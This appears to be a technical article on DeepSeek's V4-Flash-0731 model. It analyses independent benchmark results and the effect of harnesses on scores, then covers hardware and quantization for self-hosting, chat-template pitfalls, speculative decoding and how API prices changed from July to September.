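Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each task has its own environment, a human-written solution and automatic tests, according to the abstract of *Terminal-Bench*. The tasks include assembling proteins, debugging code and fixing security holes. Version 2.1 repaired 28 tasks from the previous version. Before the repair, one task's instructions specified a query in one database language while its tests required another, so a model could follow the instructions and fail, according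 to the benchmark's site (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 long programming tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, says Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. The agent works without internet access. A hidden program checks whether the changed software behaves correctly, whatever approach the agent took.

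CyberGym tests whether an agent can find vulnerabilities in software, a skill useful to both attackers and defenders. Toolathlon, short for "Tool Decathlon", gives agents long tasks across everyday applications such as calendars and online shops, so it depends less on programming than on repeatedly choosing the right tool. Agents' Last Exam covers professional work in many fields and is hard enough that V4-Flash-0731 and Opus 4.8 each completed only about a quarter of it.

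### DeepSeek's set-up and its harness

For the public coding tests, DeepSeek ran V4-Flash-0731 at max reasoning effort, with a temperature of 1.0 and a "top p" of 0.95. The last two settings control how the software picks each token. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a top p of 0.95 limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The software picks among these at random, so two runs of the same task can differ. The model card doesn't give the number of runs.

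The harness was the "minimal mode" of DeepSeek Harness, which DeepSeek had not yet released, so nobody else could reproduce the set-up for the first two weeks. On August 13, alongside V4-Pro-0813, the company published the harness as open-source software in what it calls a developer preview. According to DeepSeek's product page, minimal mode has only a shell tool, for running commands, and a file editor. The standard mode has the full set of tools, and in another mode the model writes code to coordinate many tool calls. DeepSeek Harness also logs everything the model receives, including the system prompt, so an outsider who repeats a test can see what help the model had.

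DeepSeek Harness has since become its own product. DeepSeek reported 1.54 million daily users in early November, a figure nobody has audited, according to Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*. The wide use makes the benchmark results more relevant to customers, although most of them presumably use a fuller mode than the one DeepSeek tested.

DeepSeek's note on the harness covers only V4-Flash-0731's coding tests, not the previews, GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8 or tests outside coding, such as Toolathlon. The table may compare models that ran in different harnesses. GLM-5.2's DeepSWE score of 46.2 also appears in LLM Stats' *DeepSWE*, which describes the test as running in mini-SWE-agent, a simple public harness from Princeton. DeepSeek probably copied that score from elsewhere.

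### How much difference a harness makes

The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* shows that the choice of harness can change a score substantially, though the effect varies by model. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 66.1% in OpenAI's own Codex and 36.9% in Terminus 2, the harness that Terminal-Bench's developers provide. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 22 points lower in Terminus 2 than in Codex. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 differed by only about six points between Claude Code and Terminus 2, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better in Terminus 2 than in Google's own harness.

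Small formatting errors are one way this happens. yage.ai's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) collects reports from developers that the model sometimes wrote file paths as web links, or sent a list to a tool as quoted text. A strict harness rejects such a call, so the agent wastes a step or gets stuck, while a tolerant harness repairs the call and continues. The same model would therefore get different scores on the two harnesses without any difference in programming ability. Harnesses such as Terminus can also make V4 models lose their earlier reasoning, as DeepSeek warned in April.

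### Was the DeepSWE jump real?

The rise from 7.3 to 54.4 on DeepSWE is the most surprising result in the table. yage.ai's article, published the day after the release, gave good reasons to doubt it. DeepSeek had used its own unreleased harness, while the scores on Datacurve's public leaderboard came from mini-SWE-agent. V4-Flash-0731 was not yet on that leaderboard. Datacurve had also published the tasks and the grading software in May, so developers could have tuned a model or a harness to them.

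Results from the standard harness settled the first of these doubts within a week. Together AI's *DeepSeek-V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE* (2026), which analyses the published records of 452 attempts, gives V4-Flash-0731 a score of 53.3%, plus or minus 4. DeepSeek's own figure is only 1.1 points higher. Together AI sells access to open-weight models and so has an interest in their reputation, but its article ranks V4-Flash-0731 30th among 52 combinations of model and reasoning effort and calls it "mid-pack".

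The old score also needs checking, because DeepSeek could have made the jump look bigger by testing the Preview in an unsuitable harness. The public leaderboard allows a partial check. V4-Pro Preview scored 12.8 in DeepSeek's table, somewhat better than the 8% that yage.ai reports for it on the leaderboard. V4-Flash Preview is smaller, so it would presumably have scored around 8% or below in mini-SWE-agent.

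In the same public harness, a larger DeepSeek model from April solved 8% of the tasks and the smaller one from July solved 53%. DeepSeek's choice of harness can therefore account for at most a few points of the 47-point gap in its table. Datacurve corrected some tasks in June, but *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports pass rates and a ranking close to the originals, so the change of version can't explain the gap either.

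Nearly all of the jump therefore comes from the new weights. Part of the improvement may be in working reliably inside a plain harness, without making malformed calls or losing track of the task, rather than in writing better programs, though customers benefit from both.

DeepSeek may also have trained on tasks very similar to DeepSWE's, which running the same test again can't rule out. The company builds practice tasks from public GitHub projects, and Datacurve's 91 projects are public. There is no direct evidence that DeepSeek trained on the benchmark itself. The best check is to look at tests with different material, and V4-Flash-0731 improved on those too, though by less.

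### How reliable the agent is on a single attempt

The DeepSWE records also show variation between attempts that a single percentage doesn't capture. V4-Flash-0731 attempted each of the 113 tasks four times. It solved 23 tasks every time, failed 22 every time, and had mixed results on the other 68, more than half of the benchmark.

The score therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. The 53.3% is the average success rate of a single attempt, which benchmark tables call "pass@1". The score rises to 80.5% if one success in four attempts is enough ("pass@4"). Pass@4 is a fair measure for a customer whose own tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but it greatly overstates the success rate for someone who accepts the first answer.

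Results also varied by programming language and type of task. Together AI reports success rates of 62% in Go and 55% in Rust, but 35% in JavaScript. The model did best on database queries and configuration files, at 78%, and worst on analysing programs, at 33%. These subsets contain far fewer than 113 tasks, so the figures are imprecise. A team that works mainly in JavaScript still has reason to test the model on its own code before relying on the headline score.

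### What Artificial Analysis found

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models from many developers, published its own results for V4-Flash-0731 on the day of the release. The model scored 50 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, up from 40 for V4-Flash Preview and six points above V4-Pro Preview. It matched Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and scored one point below GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and seven below Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight model.

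Artificial Analysis gives the new score and the gain for most of the individual tests. The Preview's scores in the table below are the new scores minus the gains, except for GDPval-AA and AA-Omniscience, where Artificial Analysis gives both models' scores.

| Test | What it measures | V4-Flash Preview | V4-Flash-0731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work tasks, as an agent | 1,189 | 1,559 |
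| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 62% | 79% |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Using tools in banking scenarios | 23% | 31% |
| CritPt | Physics reasoning | 8% | 17% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 45% | 50% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult academic questions | 32% | 37% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 63% | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% |
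| AA-Omniscience | Factual reliability | −23 | −16 |

The GDPval-AA figures are Elo ratings, like those used in chess, and come from comparing models' work on the same task. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is *d* points ahead of another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. With its gain of 370 points, V4-Flash-0731 should beat its predecessor about 89% of the time. It should beat GLM-5.2 (1,510) about 57% of the time and Kimi K3 (1,687) about 32% of the time.

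The model improved on every test, with large gains on agent work and small ones on long documents and science questions. This fits the explanation that DeepSeek mostly added training on agent tasks. The model still scored only 31% on the banking test, which is poor for anyone who wants it to manage customers' accounts.

Two other evaluations are consistent with this. In CodeArena WebDev, developers see two models' attempts at the same web page and choose the better one. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that V4-Flash-0731 entered at 1,577 points, seventh overall and third among open-weight models. Because people judge newly generated pages, a company can't prepare by training on an answer key. The evaluator Vals AI ranked the model 14th of 42 on its own index, with 63.95%. Both evaluations used high reasoning effort instead of max, so their results are for a slightly different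 configuration from the one DeepSeek tested.

### Is it 79 or 82.7?

*DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* also gives a Terminal-Bench score of 82.7% for V4-Flash-0731, up from 61.8%, in a passage about what independent evaluators found. Both numbers match DeepSeek's own, so the article appears to have mixed the company's figures in with the evaluator's. Artificial Analysis's independent score was 79%.

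The difference hardly matters in practice, because a test of 89 tasks can't measure a model that precisely. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score and what it would get on an endless supply of similar tasks. For a pass rate of 80% on 89 tasks, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 89), or about 0.042. A score of 80% is therefore uncertain by about four points in either direction, and the error will be larger than that about a third of the time. The gap between 79% and 82.7% is 3.7 points, or about three tasks.

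The formula slightly overstates the problem here. Both evaluators used the same 89 tasks, so neither had an easier selection, and repeated runs average out some of the luck. DeepSeek probably repeated its runs, since no whole number of tasks out of 89 comes to 82.7%. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the margins are between two and three points for most models. The two harnesses may really differ by a few points, but these results can't establish it.

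In DeepSeek's table, V4-Flash-0731 scores 1.7 points above GLM-5.2 and 2.3 below Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench. By the same calculation, neither gap means much. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has Opus 4.8 at 78.9%, six points lower than in DeepSeek's table, which would put it behind V4-Flash-0731. The improvement of about 21 points over V4-Flash Preview is far too big to be luck, and Artificial Analysis found a gain of 17. Artificial Analysis also scored the Preview at 62%, in line with DeepSeek's 61.8%, so DeepSeek did not exaggerate the gain by understating the old model's score.

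### What a score of −16 means

AA-Omniscience tests whether a model answers factual questions correctly and whether it declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer adds zero. Overall scores run from −100 to 100.

V4-Flash-0731 answered 37% of the questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 84%. It is easy to read this as 84% of its answers being false. In fact, as yage.ai explains, the rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right, and gives the share of those on which it produced a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none at all. The remaining 63% of questions are therefore the starting point:

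- Wrong answers: 0.84 × 63% ≈ 53% of all questions
- Score: 37 − 53 = −16

The model declined to answer or gave a partial answer on the remaining 10%. When it gave a full answer, it was wrong about 59% of the time (53 out of 90). The questions are deliberately hard, so its error rate in everyday use should be much lower.

V4-Flash Preview also got 37% right, but it gave a wrong answer to about 95% of the rest, for a score of −23. The new model recalls no more facts than the old one, but it declines to answer slightly more often, on about one question in ten instead of one in thirty. For factual questions, it is better to give the model documents or a search tool than to rely on its memory.

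The hallucination rate is a poor way to compare models that differ in knowledge. Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 85% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, about the same as for V4-Flash-0731. But Terra answers about 46% of the questions correctly, according to yage.ai, which leaves fewer questions on which it can hallucinate, and its score works out to roughly zero.

### V4-Pro-0813 and the limits of a larger model

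DeepSeek reported similar jumps for the larger V4-Pro-0813, from 12.8 to 62.7 on DeepSWE and from 52.7 to 83.3 on CyberGym. As with V4-Flash, the public records support the DeepSWE result. Together AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 vs GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE* (2026) gives 62.8%, plus or minus 3.1.

*DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects three Terminal-Bench scores for V4-Pro-0813, each from a different harness. They appear here with the matching scores for V4-Flash-0731.

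| Evaluator | Harness | V4-Flash-0731 | V4-Pro-0813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Harness, minimal mode | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| Artificial Analysis | Terminus 2 | 79 | 78.7 |
| Vals AI | Its own | not given | 54.7 |

The same weights produced scores 33 points apart. Vals AI may have used a lower reasoning effort, as it did with V4-Flash, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. A harness that discards the model's reasoning or rejects its tool calls could explain it. Anyone planning to use a DeepSeek model in an existing harness should test it there before relying on these scores.

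V4-Pro leads V4-Flash by five points in DeepSeek's tests but by only one point on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where V4-Pro-0813 scored 53 and V4-Flash-0731 scored 52. V4-Pro entered the WebDev arena in tenth place out of 115 models. V4-Flash had entered higher two weeks earlier, but the competition had changed by then. The strongest evidence for the larger model is its lead of nine or ten points on DeepSWE, with both models run in the same public harness. For most other work, these results give customers little reason to pay more for it.

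Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Claude Opus 5* gives V4-Flash a score of 52 and Opus 5 a score of 63. That 11-point gap is a better indication of V4-Flash's distance from the leading models than anything in DeepSeek's own table. V4-Flash had scored 50 on July 31, and the two-point rise comes from a revision of Artificial Analysis' index rather than a further improvement in the model.

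Since August 13, anyone has been able to rerun DeepSeek's public tests in the original harness. The outside results for Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE come from other harnesses, so they don't strictly reproduce DeepSeek's experiment, but they are more useful for judging how well the models adapt. DeepSeek's figures appear to be the only ones for the other seven rows of the July table.

### Where the Flash models stand in late 2026

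Willison noted in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”* (2026) that by August 17, Qwen 3.8 27B had matched V4-Flash-0731's score of 52 on the Intelligence Index with less than a tenth as many parameters. In November, Artificial Analysis listed V4-Flash-0731 as deprecated and recommended V4.1 Flash instead. The current version of the index, 5.0.1, has no score for V4-Flash-0731, so the model has no exact rank among today's models.

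V4.1 Flash, the successor to V4-Flash-0731, is a moderately better model, with most of the progress in agent work and in declining to answer instead of guessing. It scored 40 on version 4.3 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*. That score isn't directly comparable with V4-Flash-0731's 52, because Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests with harder ones. On the tests that stayed the same, V4.1 Flash has 1,632 points on GDPval-AA, compared with 1,559 for V4-Flash-0731, and −5 on AA-Omniscience, compared with −16. It also gained two points each on SciCode and Humanity's Last Exam but lost three on CritPt.

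V4.1 Flash is also far behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis measured it at 27% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a much harder successor to the test in DeepSeek's table. In Snorkel AI's late-November list for the same benchmark, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 60.9%. The two sources may have used different harnesses, which could explain some of the gap but probably not most of it.

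V4-Flash-0731 scored 25.2% on Agents' Last Exam in July, within half a point of Opus 4.8. By late November, the top scores on a revised version of the exam were 47.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 46.9% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 46.7% for Alibaba's Qwen 4.

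## Running V4-Flash and working out its cost

The cost of a job on V4-Flash depends on its size, when it runs, and which host runs it. DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Flash-0731 once, then retired it from the API in September. Its customers now get V4.1 Flash at a different price.

### Sending requests through an API

To use DeepSeek's API, a program needs the server's address, a key that identifies the customer, and the name of a model. DeepSeek currently calls its small model "deepseek-flash". OpenRouter lists the July model as "deepseek-v4-flash-0731". Because this name includes the date, a program that uses it won't switch to a newer model without anyone noticing.

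DeepSeek accepts requests in formats that OpenAI and Anthropic designed for their own models, so developers can switch without rewriting much code. One of these formats is OpenAI's Responses API, which is meant for agents. OpenAI's own version can store a conversation between requests, search a customer's files and continue a long job in the background.

DeepSeek's version supports only some of this. Agentpedia (2026), a developer guide, compiled the gaps from DeepSeek's documentation on launch day. Streaming, web search and developer-defined tools all worked. DeepSeek rejected some unsupported requests with an error, such as a text longer than the context window, but ignored others without warning. For example, a developer could set a maximum number of tool calls and get a normal reply, although DeepSeek was not enforcing the limit. Images caused a worse problem because V4-Flash reads only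 text. DeepSeek replaced each image with a placeholder, so an agent asked to check a screenshot could describe a page it had never received. V4.1 Flash accepts images, which should remove this problem for DeepSeek's current customers.

Developers should therefore enforce their own limits on tool calls, running time and spending. They also have to store the conversation themselves, because DeepSeek doesn't do so in this format. The program resends the whole history with every request, and this repetition makes up most of an agent's input.

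DeepSeek supplied a set-up script for Codex version 0.144.0 or later. The script edits a settings file that Codex's command-line program shares with the ChatGPT desktop app and an extension for the VS Code editor, so all three switch to DeepSeek's model. It also leaves the customer's API key in the file as plain text. Agentpedia recommends backing up the settings first, moving the key out of the file afterwards, and trying the new configuration on an unimportant project.

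### Choosing the reasoning effort

A host's default reasoning effort may be too low for the task. Willison tested this on launch day by asking V4-Flash for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle. The model can't generate images directly, so it has to write code that draws the picture from lines and shapes, and work out where each part belongs. At OpenRouter's default setting, the pelican hovered above a bicycle with a broken frame and unattached handlebars. With reasoning effort set to "high", it sat on a recognisable bicycle with its wings on the handlebars and one foot on the pedal.

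This comparison used one drawing at each setting, and the software picks tokens partly at random, so a second drawing at the default might have been better. However, reasoning also helped the Preview far more on some tasks than on others. It makes sense to set the effort explicitly, start with "high", and use "max" only where it improves results on the customer's own tasks.

DeepSeek bills reasoning as output, the most expensive kind of token. The limit for one answer is 384,000 tokens, which would have cost about 11 cents at launch prices and 51 cents at the highest price DeepSeek later charged. Few answers come near that length, but an agent stuck in a loop might, so setting a lower limit is an easy precaution.

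### What hardware the model needs

The 167-gigabyte download is too big for any ordinary graphics card. The processors that run the model, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) in a data centre, need enough memory to hold the weights, the key-value cache and intermediate results.

The example in DeepSeek's model card runs V4-Flash on one server with four NVIDIA GB300 GPUs. It uses vLLM, an open-source program that loads a model and handles requests from many users. Each GPU has its own copy of the attention parts and serves its own share of the requests, while the experts are spread across all four. This setup is meant for a busy service, and a smaller team can manage with less hardware.

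Two NVIDIA H200 GPUs are enough to run V4-Flash, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). Yotta Labs rents out GPUs, but the arithmetic supports its claim. Two H200s together have 282 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 115 gigabytes after loading the weights. At roughly 3.5 gigabytes of cache per million tokens, that would hold about 30 maximum-length conversations. The real number is lower because the sliding windows and intermediate results also need space, but memory for long texts is clearly not the main obstacle.

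V4.1 Flash is much harder to host. It has 552 billion parameters and takes up about 510 gigabytes, so Yotta Labs recommends a server with eight GPUs. Its cache is a quarter as large per token, but this helps little because the weights take up three times as much memory. An organisation that has to keep its data on its own machines may therefore have good reason to stay with the July model, even though V4.1 Flash scores higher.

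### Quantized versions

Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer bits. A version of V4-Flash-0731 quantized to 3 bits per weight runs on a machine with 110 gigabytes of memory, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. This is roughly as expected, since 284 billion weights at 3 bits each take up 106.5 gigabytes. A desktop or high-end laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory shared by its processors would have enough.

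Speed depends largely on how quickly the machine can read its memory. For each new token, it must read the 13 billion parameters in use, which take up about 5 gigabytes at 3 bits each. Memory that delivers 500 gigabytes per second limits it to about 100 tokens per second without speculative decoding. The real speed will be lower, because quantized versions usually keep some weights at higher precision and the machine does more than read weights.

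The smaller 3-bit version is also somewhat less accurate. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash to tolerate 4-bit rounding in its experts, but not 3-bit rounding, so scores for the original download may not apply to the 3-bit version. Testing it on long tasks is worthwhile before choosing it for agent work, because one malformed tool call can ruin an hour of progress.

NVIDIA (2026) published a quantized version of V4-Flash that is slightly larger than DeepSeek's download. The experts were already in a 4-bit format, in which each group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, a number that multiplies every weight in the group. NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, has an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which raises the average from 4.25 to 4.5 bits per weight and adds about 9 gigabytes across the experts. The conversion is meant to suit NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and leaves the weights' 4-bit values unchanged.

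NVIDIA compared the two versions on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek's weights | NVIDIA's version |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| AA-LCR | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 98.7 | 97.9 |
| SciCode | 51.7 | 52.1 |
| IFBench | 75.8 | 75.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 74.7 | 73.7 |

The scores differ by at most one point, and the converted version is ahead on SciCode, so the conversion seems to do little harm. On Terminal-Bench, NVIDIA measured 74.7 for DeepSeek's original weights, eight points below DeepSeek's own figure, which adds to the earlier evidence about harnesses.

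### The missing chat template

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous string of text, so software has to join the messages and insert special markers to show who wrote what, where the reasoning begins and where a tool's output ends. Most open models come with a chat template, a short script that does this, usually written in the Jinja language.

V4-Flash-0731 has no Jinja template. DeepSeek instead supplies Python scripts with one function that converts messages into the model's format and another that separates its output into reasoning, answer and tool calls. The automatically generated instructions on Hugging Face include a code sample that requires the missing template, so the sample fails with an error in recent versions of the library it uses.

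An error is at least easy to notice. A prompt in the wrong format may still produce fluent text, because the model will continue almost any string. Chat models in general show a few typical symptoms when this happens:

- The model continues the user's message instead of answering it.
- It finishes its answer and then writes the user's next message as well.
- Special markers appear in the visible text.
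- The answers are merely worse than expected, or the model forgets earlier steps.

Reasoning that appears inside the answer, or a tool call that arrives as plain text and never runs, usually has a different cause. The model's output may be correct, but the server isn't separating the reasoning and tool calls from the answer. In vLLM and the similar program SGLang, the operator has to turn on the right V4 parsers for both. NVIDIA's example commands include these settings.

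The last symptom in the list is the hardest to trace. DeepSeek's function takes the reasoning effort as an input and writes it into the prompt. A home-made template could leave it out, causing the model to run at the wrong level. The surest check is to pass the same conversation through DeepSeek's script and the server's software, then compare the two output strings character by character. DeepSeek provides test cases for this.

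DeepSeek recommends sampling at a temperature of 1.0, with a top p of 0.95 for agents and 1.0 for everything else. Many programs default to a lower temperature, so this setting is worth checking.

### Speculative decoding and DSpark

Generating text one token at a time wastes much of a GPU's capacity. To produce a single token, the GPU reads billions of weights from memory and does relatively little arithmetic with each. Checking several tokens at once takes more arithmetic, but the GPU can reuse many of the weights it has already read.

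Speculative decoding takes advantage of this. A small, fast network drafts the next few tokens, and the main model processes the whole draft in one pass. It accepts tokens from left to right until it rejects one, then supplies a replacement and discards the rest of the draft. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token of its own. Each pass therefore produces at least one token.

This does not have to change what the model writes. Suppose the draft's next token is "the", and the main model would have chosen "the" 80% of the time. The software accepts "the" with 80% probability. If it rejects "the", it picks from the main model's other options in their original proportions. "The" still comes up 80% of the time, as it would without the draft, so a bad draft slows generation without making the output worse.

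DeepSeek attached a drafting module called DSpark to V4-Flash-0731. Some sources include DSpark's parameters in the model's total, which gives 304 billion instead of the usual 284 billion. Users can turn DSpark on with a single setting, and the model card's example has it draft seven tokens at a time.

The gain depends on how often the main model accepts a draft token. If *k* is the number of tokens in the draft and *a* is the chance that the main model accepts each one after accepting those before it, the expected number of tokens per pass is:

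1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

The 1 is the token that the main model always supplies. The model accepts the first draft token with probability *a* and the second with probability *a*², because it must accept the first too, and so on. With seven draft tokens and an assumed acceptance rate of 0.8, the formula gives (1 − 0.8⁸) / 0.2, or about 4.2 tokens per pass. An acceptance rate of 0.6 gives 2.5 tokens, and 0.9 gives 5.7. Longer drafts soon add little, since even an endless draft would average only 5 tokens per pass at a rate of 0.8.

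Real acceptance rates vary with the text, since repetitive code is easier to predict than an original argument. The formula also does not account for the last tokens of a draft usually being less reliable than the first.

The speed-up will also be smaller than the number of tokens per pass. Drafting takes time, and checking several tokens takes longer than processing one, especially in a mixture of experts. One token uses six of the 256 selectable experts in a layer. If eight tokens were routed independently, they would use about 44, so the GPU would read far more weights than for one token. Neighbouring tokens probably share some experts, which reduces the extra reading. A server with many simultaneous users already reads most of the experts and has less idle capacity, so DSpark may help it less than a single user.

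DeepSeek's model card gives no measured speed-up for DSpark. NVIDIA copied the module into its version without testing it, and advises users to check that it works before they rely on it. The available speed measurements are for whole services, so they don't separate the effect of DSpark from those of hardware and demand. DeepSeek's API produced 122.7 tokens per second at launch, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. By mid-September, Artificial Analysis had measured V4.1 Flash at 214 tokens per second, which Yotta Labs describes as about the same speed as V4-Flash. An operator can measure DSpark's effect in an afternoon by running the same requests with the module on and off.

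### What an agent session cost at launch

On July 31, DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens, $0.0028 per million for cache hits and $0.28 per million output tokens. A cache hit is input that the server has already processed in an earlier request. Agents get many cache hits because they keep resending the same history.

An agent might make 40 requests, each adding 5,000 tokens to the context, such as a file or the output of a command. The first request then contains 5,000 tokens and the last contains 200,000. In total the agent sends about 4 million input tokens, but only 200,000 of them, or 5%, are new. If it also writes 2,000 tokens per request, it produces 80,000 output tokens.

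The cost of such a session is:

C = I × (h × p₁ + (1 − h) × p₂) + O × p₃

*I* and *O* are the input and output tokens in millions, *h* is the share of input that hits the cache, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the prices for cache hits, other input and output. At launch prices:

- Cache hits: 3.8 × $0.0028 = $0.011
- Other input: 0.2 × $0.14 = $0.028
- Output: 0.08 × $0.28 = $0.022

The total is about $0.06. Without caching, all 4 million input tokens would be priced at $0.14 per million, and the session would cost $0.58, more than nine times as much.

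If the share of cache hits fell from 95% to 80%, the session would cost $0.14, more than double. This can happen by accident, because the server can reuse earlier work only up to the first token that differs. If a program puts the current time at the top of every request, the server can't reuse anything after it. Putting unchanging instructions and tool descriptions first, and anything that changes at the end, lets the server reuse more of its earlier work.

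Cheap sessions also make repeated attempts practical. On DeepSWE, four attempts gave V4-Flash-0731 a much better chance of success than one. Four sessions like the one above would have cost about 24 cents. But if a programmer has to read all four results, their time will cost far more than the tokens.

### GPT-5.6 Luna and the cost per task

OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 Luna model much cheaper on July 30, the day before V4-Flash-0731 came out. Input fell from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens and output from $6 to $1.20, a cut of 80% in both cases. Luna was the closest match to V4-Flash-0731 among OpenAI's models, one point ahead on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

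At those rates, the example session without caching would have cost $0.90 on Luna and $0.58 on V4-Flash. The comparison with caching also depends on Luna's price for cache hits. If that was a tenth of the normal input price, the rate OpenAI later charged for GPT-6 Luna, the session with caching would have cost about $0.21, or three and a half times as much as on V4-Flash.

A comparison like this works only if both models use the same number of tokens, and they don't. One may reason for longer, take more steps or split the same text into more pieces. The cost per task accounts for these differences. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that when Artificial Analysis ran both models through its index at max effort, V4-Flash-0731 cost an average of $0.03 per task and Luna $0.05. Luna therefore cost well under twice as much per task, which suggests that V4-Flash needed more tokens to do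 the same work.

V4-Flash cost $0.03 per task, compared with $0.05 for Luna and $0.50 for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the same index score as V4-Flash. The article's conclusion that V4-Flash comes close to proprietary models "at well under half their cost per task" is therefore true of Gemini but not of Luna, since $0.03 is 60% of $0.05. Before OpenAI's price cut, Luna would have cost roughly $0.25 per task if the cut applied equally to all kinds of token. The conclusion would then have been true of Luna too, so DeepSeek's launch looked less dramatic than it would have a week earlier.

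Willison thought on launch day that V4-Flash might be the best value available for its level of intelligence. Artificial Analysis's chart supported that at the time. V4-Flash cost about $0.028 per task, while most models with higher scores cost $0.40 to $3. But the chart used launch prices, which lasted 17 days.

### The August price rise

In July, DeepSeek warned customers on its price page that it would double its regular rates during Beijing business hours, but it gave no starting date. This peak pricing took effect on August 17, when DeepSeek also raised the regular rates.

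In early September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4-Flash at $0.22 for input, $0.007 for cache hits and $0.66 for output outside peak hours, and twice as much at peak. DeepSeek describes the off-peak rates as half the peak rates, but APIYI (2026), which resells access to models, pointed out that they were still higher than the old prices. The off-peak price of output was 2.4 times its launch price.

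The cost of the example session rose from $0.06 to $0.12 off-peak and $0.25 at peak. Under the policy DeepSeek had announced in July, the session would have cost $0.12 at peak, so customers were now paying the expected peak price during off-peak hours.

Peak hours run from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 in Beijing, Monday to Friday. That is 35 hours a week, about a fifth of the total, so a workload spread evenly over the week costs 21% more than the off-peak rate. On the east coast of the United States, the peak falls in the late evening and early morning. But in Berlin, the second period covers the morning, from 7:00 to 11:00 in winter, so work that can wait, such as sorting a backlog of bug reports, is cheaper in the afternoon.

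The rise also ended V4-Flash's advantage in cost per task over Luna, its closest American rival, after little more than two weeks. DeepSeek's off-peak prices rose to between 1.6 and 2.5 times their launch level, depending on the type of token. A task that cost 3 cents in July would have cost roughly 5 to 7 cents off-peak and 9 to 15 cents at peak, compared with 5 cents on Luna, assuming Luna's price had not changed.

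### V4.1 Flash and the September cut

DeepSeek never sold V4-Flash at the lower prices it introduced on September 10. In the same hour, it replaced the model with V4.1 Flash, and requests for V4-Flash went to the new model from then on. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek宣布下调Flash系列API价格，最高降幅60%* (2026) reported the cut a day earlier, when the only Flash models on the list were V4-Flash and its experimental vision version, so readers could reasonably have expected V4-Flash to get cheaper.

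The new off-peak prices are $0.15 for input, $0.003 for cache hits and $0.60 for output, and peak prices are again double. The example session costs $0.09 off-peak and $0.18 at peak.

The headline cut of up to 60% applied only to cache hits, and only to prices in yuan, where the off-peak price fell from 0.05 to 0.02 yuan. The price of other input fell by a third, and the price of output by a ninth. In the example session, cache hits make up 95% of the input but only a fifth of the August bill, so the total in dollars fell by about 28%. That total was still almost 50% higher than at launch, though the model was better.

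DeepSeek (2026) attributed the cut to the new architecture of V4.1 Flash, which it said needs a quarter of the GPU memory and an eighth of the disk storage for its cache. It added that cache hits often account for a large share of an agent's costs. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, made the same point about agents that work repeatedly with the same code and instructions. The share grows with the length of the session, because a longer session sends the same history more times.

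The table compares the example session at each of DeepSeek's prices. The first three price columns are in dollars per million tokens.

| Model and price period | Cache hit | Other input | Output | Session | Without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash-0731, launch | 0.0028 | 0.14 | 0.28 | $0.06 | $0.58 |
| V4-Flash-0731, from August 17, off-peak | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.66 | $0.12 | $0.93 |
| V4-Flash-0731, from August 17, peak | 0.014 | 0.44 | 1.32 | $0.25 | $1.87 |
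| V4.1 Flash, from September 10, off-peak | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.60 | $0.09 | $0.65 |
| V4.1 Flash, from September 10, peak | 0.006 | 0.30 | 1.20 | $0.18 | $1.30 |
| V4-Pro-0813, off-peak | 0.022 | 0.66 | 1.98 | $0.37 | $2.80 |
| V4-Pro-0813, peak | 0.044 | 1.32 | 3.96 | $0.75 | $5.60 |

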